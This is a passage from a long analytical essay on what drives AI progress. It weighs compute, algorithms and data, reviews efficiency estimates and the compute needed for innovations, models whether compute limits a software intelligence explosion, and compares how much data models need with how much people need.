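Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates and report that compute was still the largest contributor. But the components they list for that comparison add up to a gain of 1.2 in log-odds, while their stated total is 2.5 and the two models' scores imply 1.8. The repeated analysis therefore does little to support the exact percentage.

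The estimate of shared progress is also shaky. Nearly all of the 7.5-fold gain appears between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. Among the ten major developers alone, the gain is only about 2.2-fold and isn't statistically distinguishable from no gain.

A second test, using hard maths problems, gave broadly similar results, with shared progress having the same effect as an 11-fold increase in compute. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models because the data don't include the compute they use while answering. When the researchers added ten of them, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier. The figures therefore describe the period just before reasoning models became dominant.

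The "secret sauce" can't resolve the disagreement over data either, because the regression attributes a small model's unusually high scores to the company whether they came from a clever training method, carefully chosen text or the outputs of a stronger model. Data is probably part of the explanation for Microsoft, whose researchers had trained small models on textbook-style examples.

### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

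One reason people disagree about algorithmic progress is that they use the term for very different things. Byrnes sorts them into five categories:

- Improvements to the learning algorithm itself. He thinks the transformer and Chinchilla mattered a great deal, and that everything else since 2018 has added perhaps a factor of ten, or about 30% a year.
- Methods that let a model handle long passages without running out of memory. He considers these very important but can't put a number on them.
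- Optimisations for particular hardware. A careless first version may leave room for a 20-fold gain, but a chip can't do more than 100% of its possible work, so these gains run out.
- Better data, including expert examples, synthetic text and distillation.
- Changes that are hard to express as compute savings, such as training on human ratings, reasoning before answering, and working with images or software tools.

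Some readers wanted to move items between the categories. One argued that reinforcement learning (RL) is clearly an efficiency gain, because a smaller model trained with it can match a larger one trained without it. The same reader pointed out that practice problems for RL would have been useless before anyone had invented the training method, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused more of the improvement. Any attempt to divide the credit faces this difficulty, including between the transformer and compute.

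Byrnes tested his categories on nanochat. On a log scale, his guess at what made it 600 times cheaper than GPT-2, seven years later, looks like this:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8× | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Optimisation for the hardware | 2.5× | 14% |

Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or a factor of about 1.9 a year. Excluding better data as well, it is 12.5-fold, or a factor of about 1.4 a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of the saving comes from the switch away from LSTMs. The table shows how much the yearly rate depends on which factors it includes, although only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend.

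### Why yearly estimates run from about 3 to 60 times

Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, which means that methods got about 2.8 times more efficient each year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about four times a year. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40% because they have to exchange more data. If its engineers then get the share back to 60%, they have made training 1.5 times more efficient. But an outsider who assumed 60% for all the new chips has already counted that gain.

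Estimates based on benchmarks tend to be higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. The models within each generation share a recipe but differ in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

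The estimate ranges from 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone give a rate of about 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 models about 20×. The Llama 3.1 models benefited less from extra compute, for reasons the researchers don't know, so the calculation attributes more of the improvement to methods. Epoch AI warns more generally that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

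The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently. It estimates that efficiency rose by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, including gains from post-training.

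MIRI's figure measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. A follower can often reach that capability by distilling a stronger model, and the compute used to train the stronger model isn't counted in the follower's total. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from its estimate for this reason. Developers of recent models are also more likely to have tuned them to well-known tests, whose questions may have leaked into the training data. Reasoning models do well with less training partly because they use more compute when they answer.

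Mertens and colleagues found the same contrast between catching up and advancing. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years. It fell almost 8,000-fold when they included small developers, some of whom may have built on larger models.

| Study | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Old and new methods at 2023 compute, extrapolated from small models | 2.1× |
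| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute to reach a given error on text, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Compute for a given MMLU-Pro score, shared progress only | about 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute for a given capability, among the most capable models | 6× (range 1–50) |
| MIRI | Compute for a given capability, among the most efficient models | 16–60× |

How much progress is credited to algorithms also depends on which capability researchers choose as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains this for image recognition. Better algorithms look unimportant if an early design can reach the target with a little more compute, but they appear to explain nearly everything if that design could never reach it.

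Which rate in the table suits a race forecast depends on whether the forecast is about the leader or its followers. A rate for the most capable models, probably between 2 and 10 times a year, is more useful for predicting how quickly the leader will advance on a fixed set of chips. MIRI's rate is closer to what a follower experiences, and it suggests that a rule based on a fixed amount of training compute would soon miss many capable models.

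### What each view can claim

Compute has probably contributed more to progress since 2012 than any other input. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues support this, since most of the algorithmic gain they found would have been much smaller without the growth in compute. This is less certain for recent years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. On a log scale, that growth accounts for 56% of progress if methods improve threefold a year, but only 44% if they improve sixfold.

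These shares also reflect what developers chose to increase. Compute grew a million-fold because companies were willing to pay for it. The shares don't show how far developers would have got if chips had been scarce and the same money and effort had gone into methods.

The evidence that better data drove progress varies with the period and the test. In the experiment published on Patel's website, switching from the oldest dataset to the newest improved results as much as using 12 times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, in which most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although its creators claimed a tenfold gain for their new one. Either result could explain a good part of the missing factor of 6.5. But if the 3,360-fold total were multiplied by a further 3 to 12 for data, data would still account for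 only about 12–23% of the combined gain on a log scale. Better data has probably mattered more since 2023, but none of these studies measures the effect of the expert examples and RL environments that developers now buy, so Patel's argument about recent progress is still largely untested.

Supporters of the key-insight view can point to the transformer, a single design that supplied almost three-quarters of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. This is lumpier progress than Hanson expected. Byrnes thinks the small gains since then support his view that people quickly get close to the limits of a new method, so that it would take little work to get from the first impressive version of his brain-like AI to a very powerful one. The retro transformer fits this view, because undoing several years of refinements made it only 1.33 times less efficient (or 2.7 times, by another comparison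 of the runs). Nanochat fits it less well, since Byrnes himself estimates that seven years of work after GPT-2 made training 100 times cheaper even without better hardware. He replies that much of this improvement came from data, which his kind of AI wouldn't need.

The transformer is poor evidence that an insight lets a small group do without large infrastructure. In the smallest experiments, switching from an LSTM to a modern transformer increased efficiency by a factor of about eight, so a group with little hardware would still have gained something useful. But the largest developers of 2023 gained hundreds of times more efficiency from the same published idea. A small group might not have recognised how valuable it was. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test.

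## Whether finding new ideas itself takes large amounts of compute

The key-insight view favours small groups only if a few chips are enough to find a powerful idea and confirm that it works. But researchers may be unable to recognise the best ideas until they test them on models close to the size of the leading ones. In that case, even if AGI is only one insight away, a company with large data centres will probably reach it first.

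The transformer is the best example for the view that small groups can find new ideas. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) reports that Google's researchers trained it on a single machine with eight P100 graphics chips, taking 12 hours for the base version and three and a half days for the larger one. All the models they trained for the paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. An H100 running at a quarter of its peak speed could do that in about 44 hours, which would cost around $90 to rent at $2 an hour.

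The transformer's advantage over older networks grew with compute but was already visible in small experiments, so an idea that is most valuable at large scale can still be noticeable without much compute.

### Barnett's study of 36 innovations

The estimate of 4 × 10^19 FLOP comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which examined whether other innovations took as little compute to develop. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper and added up the results. He also recorded the total speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips at once, even if only briefly.

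| Innovation | Year | Compute for the experiments | Hardware, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's memory needs among chips | 2019 | negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do the transformer's central calculation | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
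| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 | unknown |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | 4 × 10^23 | unknown |

Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways to do the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that the answers were still right. But some needed a lot of hardware. Researchers used the equivalent of about 480 H100s to test one method of dividing training among chips.

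Barnett then calculated that legally limiting each innovation's experiments to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have blocked only about half of the innovations on his list. Limiting researchers to eight H100s would also have blocked about half. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Some of the blocked innovations might have appeared anyway, because researchers under a cap could have used compute more efficiently or run their chips for longer.

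The innovations that a cap would have blocked are mostly recent. Eight of the innovations date from 2024, and seven of those took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, over 1,600 times as much as the transformer. Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold, so the cost of the experiments roughly doubled each year. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

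At the prices and speed assumed above for the transformer, 10^24 FLOP would cost about $2 million. A start-up with investors could pay that, but someone working on a gaming PC could not.

These figures understate the compute the research took. They leave out failed experiments, earlier work that each innovation built on, and most later tests at larger scale. The total for Chinchilla is less than a fifth of the compute that the 6ND rule estimates for training the Chinchilla model, so it can't include the large run that confirmed the result. Barnett also had to leave out unpublished methods from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and he didn't study post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress.

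Another problem is that the list includes only methods that succeeded. Meta and DeepSeek chose them from a huge number of published ideas, and both have large clusters for comparing methods. A small team might have had enough compute to run the original experiments for half of the list, but still not have known which published ideas to ignore. Companies also produced 29 of the 36 innovations, even though many needed little enough compute for a university to develop them. That could be because companies have more compute, but they also hire many of the best researchers, and developers tend to cite their own work.

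Barnett's study is good evidence that a small group can discover useful improvements to language models, but weaker evidence that such a group could identify the important ones and combine them into a leading system. It provides little evidence about how much compute Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm would need. The algorithm's advantages might be apparent on a single chip, or it might need a large cluster while it is still inefficient, as Greenblatt expects.

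### What AI companies spend on experiments

Leading companies act as though experiments are very valuable. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, using press reports of figures the company had shown investors. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on running its models, and $1 billion on research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion for research and development.

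Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. It chose this period to allow for the delay between training and release. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the cost. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, the run would have cost about $350 million. Epoch AI's estimate for all the final runs is around $500 million, or a tenth of the $5 billion.

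The other $4.5 billion paid for synthetic data, trial runs that prepared for a final run, and models that OpenAI never released, as well as for finding new ideas. OpenAI shared the investor figures in September 2024, so they were partly projections.

Two Chinese developers show the same pattern as OpenAI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the documents that both companies published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took about 23% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research and development compute, and 12% of the $216 million spent by Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI.

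If followers can learn from the leaders what works, they should skip many experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends on a very uncertain estimate for its video models. Without that estimate, it would be about 12% as well. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question.

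All this spending shows that experiments are worth paying for when a company has the money, but not that a company with a tenth of the compute would make only a tenth of the progress. Researchers with fewer chips would choose their experiments more carefully. Whether that would make up for the missing chips depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

### Researchers and compute as substitutes or complements

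Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it mostly can't. A common way to describe this for research is the CES formula (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective amount of research, K is research compute, L is the work of researchers (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

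With equal weights and σ = 0.5, it simplifies to

F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

Suppose K and L both start at 1, so that F is 1. If the number of researchers rises without limit while compute stays fixed, 0.5/L shrinks to zero and F approaches 1/0.5 = 2. An unlimited supply of researchers would at most double the output. With larger values of σ, extra researchers help much more:

| Researchers, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
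|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100 times as many | 1.98× | 10× | 30× |
| Unlimited | 2× | unlimited | unlimited |

This matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without a matching growth in hardware. Such systems could add much research labour but, by definition, few chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the feedback from better AI researchers could overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. But if σ is well below 1, a shortage of compute for experiments would soon limit what those researchers could do.

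### Two estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. Companies should have responded by buying a lot more compute per employee if compute and researchers are close substitutes, but should have responded less if they are complements.

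Measured this way, σ is 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. But leading models also grew enormously over the decade, so a realistic experiment that needed one chip in 2014 might have needed thousands in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments near the size of the current leading model. The estimate of σ then fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

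The two versions give different results because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same years, companies devoted a growing share of their research budgets to compute. If the input is raw compute, they bought much more of something that had become cheaper, as one would expect with substitutes. If it is frontier-sized experiments, they spent more on something that had become more expensive because they couldn't easily do without it.

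Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and no company publishes its research compute for the whole period. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is especially damaging for the second version because it keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant. The analysis therefore can't show much about how companies trade experiments against researchers.

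Whitfill described a different weakness of the first version in an online discussion. Better algorithms let researchers get more from each operation, so the effective price of compute fell faster than the price of chips. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months, the estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89. The published paper includes the same figure as a robustness check and calls it qualitatively similar, though 2.58 implies substitutes and 0.89 implies complements. With a standard error of about 0.10, 0.89 can't be distinguished from 1, the boundary between the two.

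Even if σ is 0.89, it might be a long time before compute limits research. With equal weights on compute and researchers, adding unlimited researchers to fixed compute can raise output to at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its original level. That is around 270 times for σ = 0.89 and twice for σ = 0.5. A company whose research ran even 50 times faster would gain a very large lead before the limit mattered much.

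The equal weights are a convenient assumption too. If OpenAI had all its current chips but only one researcher, applying the formula with σ = 0.5 and equal weights at that point would imply that hiring thousands of colleagues could at most double the researcher's output, which is absurd. The true limit depends on whether companies today are short of researchers or short of compute, and we can't learn which from the formula.

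In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson gives other reasons to doubt the limit. He calls a shortage of compute the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but he expects compute and researchers to substitute for each other more easily in AI than economic studies of other fields suggest. The main study in this debate looked at manufacturing plants, where a worker without a machine may have nothing to do. An AI researcher without enough chips can still think harder about which experiment to run, stop bad runs early, or test an idea on a smaller model.

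How much compute it takes to find new ideas depends largely on how far small experiments can replace large ones. If a company can reliably predict the result of a frontier-sized experiment from one that uses a thousandth of the compute, it can run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one large one. This is harder when an improvement's effect depends on scale, because the best method for a small model may not be the best for a large one. But researchers can often train several small models of increasing size and extrapolate from the trend, as they do when they fit scaling laws. They need a large experiment mainly when the results are too noisy to extrapolate or the trend might change at larger scale.

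AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour, but that AI systems could get significantly more out of experiments through better design and choice of projects. They also mentioned work that doesn't need large experiments, such as improving the software that lets a model use tools. They guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster.

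Whitfill suggests that σ might start above 1 and fall later, so that progress would accelerate for a while and then slow down. This could happen if AI researchers use up the improvements they can test with little compute, leaving only those that need large experiments.

### When improvements in software speed up the next ones

Whether a software intelligence explosion accelerates also depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Davidson measures this with a parameter r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

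Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and that every doubling of software efficiency lets twice as many of them run. Each further doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous one, but there are twice as many researchers to do the work. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, so if the first took six months, the next three would take about 5.3, 4.8 and 4.2 months. If r is 0.6, each doubling takes 59% longer than the one before, and the sequence is 6, 9.5, 15 and 24 months.

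This calculation leaves out experiment compute, so it applies only if researchers can make up for a lack of it. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, acceleration can continue indefinitely only if each discovery makes later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could also have caused an explosion. They consider this condition fairly implausible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model published in October 2026, also sets aside shortages of training and experiment compute, so it can't settle whether such shortages would prevent an explosion.

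Training compute could also limit progress. Estimates of r come from a period when developers were training increasingly large models, and some of the measured progress came from improvements that worked better as models grew. Forethought, which generally expects a software intelligence explosion, concedes that algorithmic progress might have been half as fast with training compute held constant. That would halve r, so a value of 1.2 would fall to 0.6 and progress would not accelerate. Forethought says this could "very plausibly" block an explosion. Progress would still accelerate if r started above 2.

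Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the feedback loop into a form that companies could measure. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress can keep speeding up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens when the product of three responses is above 1:

(efficiency gained from more research) × (research gained from better AI) × (better AI gained from more efficiency) > 1

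They set the return to research at 1, based on estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They measure how good AI systems are with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold gain in efficiency raises this score by about 15 points. To keep the loop going, those 15 points would have to raise research effort tenfold, or by about 15% per point.

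The actual effect so far seems to be smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress isn't self-sustaining yet but that the effect appears to be growing.

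The 15% threshold is sensitive to the return to research. They cite one estimate that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only triples, that lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the reported productivity gains would exceed. Halving the return to research, as Forethought's concession suggests, would raise the threshold to about 31%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If that added a lot of research effort, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

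Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to speed up some kinds of research more than others, partly because some ideas take more time and compute to test. An AI system can quickly test whether a piece of code runs faster, but comparing two model designs may take a long training run. Suppose two parts of training each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one part by a factor of 100 and does nothing for the other, the total falls by only about half. Rapid progress on improvements that are quick to test could therefore stall until researchers had enough compute to work on the rest.

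A company can relieve such a shortage by buying more chips. Better models bring in more revenue or investment, which pays for more experiments and further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop and expect it to be slower than the software-only loop. It favors companies with paying customers over a small group with a promising method but nothing to sell, which would have to persuade investors to pay for its large experiments.

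## How much more data models need than people, and whether the gap can be closed

People learn from fewer examples than models do. Supporters of the key-insight view take this as evidence that a much better way of learning exists, while supporters of the data view think it is why developers have to buy so many examples. Both arguments depend on how large the gap is and whether known methods could close it.

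Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million by adulthood. That total is generous, since it assumes that rate for 15 hours a day. He says frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", but that holds only at the top of his range, at about 200 trillion tokens.

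This ratio compares how much data learners take in but doesn't account for what they can do afterwards. A frontier model learns dozens of languages and more facts about law, medicine and chemistry than any one person knows. It also predicts the next word of a text better than people do. A fair comparison of sample efficiency would be based on how much text a model needs to match an 18-year-old's skills. Nobody has measured that, and the amount probably differs a lot between skills.

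### Driving and robots

Patel also compares physical skills. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's previous 16 years of life count as training.

A rough calculation gives a wider range. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles without a human driver, which at 30 miles an hour takes about 7 million hours, or 70 times as long as the 16-year-old has been awake. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system, which at the same speed takes 3,600 times as long. Neither ratio is exact, because Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles and Tesla may not train on every mile its customers drive.

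Part of this gap may come from the limited memory of the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 GB, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, whereas a brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. Smaller models need more data to reach the same error, so a driving model that has to fit in a car may need much more practice than one in a data centre. But nobody has shown that a larger model would learn to drive with as little practice as a teenager. If a known algorithm could learn to drive in 20 hours after the equivalent of 16 years of training in virtual worlds and on videos and text, car companies would presumably have tried it by now.

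Robots are a similar case. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, so the machinery can't be the main obstacle. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, yet according to Patel their robots still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. They can do narrower ones, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That result is compatible with Patel's argument, because a developer can gather many examples of such a repetitive job.

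### Evolution, the senses and practice

Many people reply that the comparison is unfair because evolution trained the brain for hundreds of millions of years, whereas a language model starts from random numbers. Patel answers that the genome is too small to store the results of that training. Even his figure of 3 GB, which is too high, is tiny next to the terabytes of parameters in a frontier model. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning, including the goals that guide it, and that people acquire the equivalent of parameters during their lives.

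The genome is too small to store a set of parameters, but a short list of good assumptions can also save a learner a lot of data. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed how heavily people rely on such assumptions by changing the appearance of a simple video game. Players normally guess at once that ladders are for climbing, spikes are dangerous and keys open doors. When the researchers disguised the objects, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and many players resorted to memorising moves. People pick up some of these assumptions in childhood, so the experiment doesn't tell us how much evolution contributed.

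Researchers can give language models a head start too. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple rules on a grid before giving it any text. The model had to infer each rule to predict the next step. It then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and starting with ten times as much web text instead helped less. Initial training can therefore help even when it contains no facts about the world, though a factor of 1.6 is tiny compared with 50,000.

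Patel adds that evolution can't explain why each further skill takes so much data. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but Patel thinks a pre-trained model does.

He underrates what models can learn within a prompt. A model can often use a new notation after one example, or an unfamiliar software library after reading the manual once. It does this without changing its parameters, because the text in the prompt changes its internal calculations. By this measure, models sometimes learn as quickly as people. But this ability depends on training with trillions of tokens, and the model loses what it learned once the text is no longer in its prompt. Experience on the job can also be too long to fit in a prompt.

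#### Sensory data

A child learns from more than words. Patel estimates that adding sights and sounds would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which shrinks the gap considerably. Counting bits of information can even reverse it. Yann LeCun calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received over 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text:

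2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 waking hours ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

He probably overestimated what each fibre carries. Measurements of guinea pig retinas by Koch and colleagues in 2006 suggest about 10 bits per second instead of 10 bytes. The two eyes also see largely the same things. With these corrections, a 12-year-old has received about 2.4 × 10^15 bits, while 40 trillion tokens of text contain about 1.6 × 10^14 bits.

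| What the comparison counts | Person | Model | Model's data relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, by adulthood | 200 million | 10–100 trillion tokens | 50,000–500,000× |
| Words and senses, in Patel's tokens | 10–100 billion | 10–100 trillion tokens | 100–10,000× |
| Bits of sight by age 12, against bits of text | 2.4 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^14 | about 1/15 |

The table shows how much the answer depends on the unit. Bits are a poor unit, because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as what they saw the second before. The last row also leaves out the images and video that many frontier models now train on.

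Blind and deaf people are better evidence than any of these calculations. Patel points out that they have the same general intelligence as everyone else, apart from skills that need the missing sense. Sight accounts for most of the data that reaches the brain, so a person born blind receives only a small part of the usual amount. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This makes it unlikely that people learn well mainly because they receive so much sensory data. It doesn't show that words are enough, because blind and deaf people still touch things, move around and deal with other people.

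#### Choosing what to practise

People also choose what to work on. A student who can't do fractions can practise them and have a teacher correct her mistakes. A model in pre-training processes whatever text comes next, including much that it can already predict. RL reduces this difference because the model learns from its own attempts.

People may also get more out of each experience by replaying it and imagining alternatives. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program from 2024, learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human baseline. But on 9 of the games, the human baseline was higher than the score of every program in the comparison. Most of those games require the player to explore a large maze or wait a long time for a reward. In Private Eye, the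 program scored about 100 points, compared with a human baseline of about 70,000.

Nobody has yet made this kind of planning work across the range of subjects that language models cover. It would probably need less data but more compute, because a program that learns less from the world has to practice more in simulation.

### How much larger models would help

Larger models need less data to reach the same error, and frontier models may still be small compared with the brain. Patel estimates that they have roughly 5 trillion parameters, compared with the brain's 100 trillion synapses. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is only a guess, models are about 20 times smaller than the brain.

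The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, with its parameter penalty A/N^a and data penalty B/D^b, puts a limit on how much extra size alone could help. Suppose a developer with a fixed amount of compute makes the model 1% larger and uses 1% less text. The parameter penalty falls by about a% of its value, and the data penalty rises by about b% of its value. At the best balance, these changes cancel out:

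a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The parameter penalty is therefore b/a times the data penalty, and the total is (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. If the number of parameters then grows without limit, the parameter penalty disappears. The model can train on a smaller amount of text, D', and still have the same total penalty:

B/D'^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

Solving this for the saving in data gives

D/D' = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, a compute-optimal model needs about 8.5 times as much data as an infinitely large model that performs equally well. This is close to the tenfold limit that Patel gives. With the corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues, the ratio is 7.1. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fits quite different exponents to a newer dataset, but these also give 8.5. At that ratio,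 an infinitely large model would still need about 1.2 trillion tokens to match a compute-optimal model trained on 10 trillion, or 6,000 times a person's 200 million words.

The derivation assumes that the original model balanced size and data to get the most from its compute. The earlier example, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, doesn't fit this assumption. Its parameter penalty is about 2.6 times its data penalty, so unlimited parameters would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 33. It would still need more than 2,000 times as much data as a person hears and reads.

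The formula also assumes that the two penalties are independent. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that this fails when text is scarce and the model trains on it repeatedly. In their experiments, a shortage of text hurt large models more than small ones, whereas the formula predicts that it hurts both equally. If this holds at larger scales, an infinitely large model would save less data than the formula suggests. But the formula also assumes that the model reads each text only once, and repeating a small dataset can help a lot.

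The calculation covers only the text needed to reach a given error, so it can't rule out Gwern's prediction that larger networks will become far more sample-efficient at new tasks. But it shows that developers can't expect to pre-train models on as few words as a person encounters just by making today's models bigger.

### Training on a human-sized supply of text

The best evidence on whether other methods could do better is *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), which studied how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. Most of its experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, about the number of words Patel thinks a person hears and reads by adulthood.

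Under the standard recipe, repeating the text or enlarging the model helps at first, but then the model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Kim and colleagues prevented much of this by increasing weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero. The best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value.

They also trained several models on the same text, each from a different random starting point, and averaged their predictions. Separately trained models tend to learn different features of the text, so their average predicts it better than any one model does. An average of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

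| Method | Reduction in text needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09× | Measured |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 2.29× | Extrapolated |
| Average of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75× | Measured |
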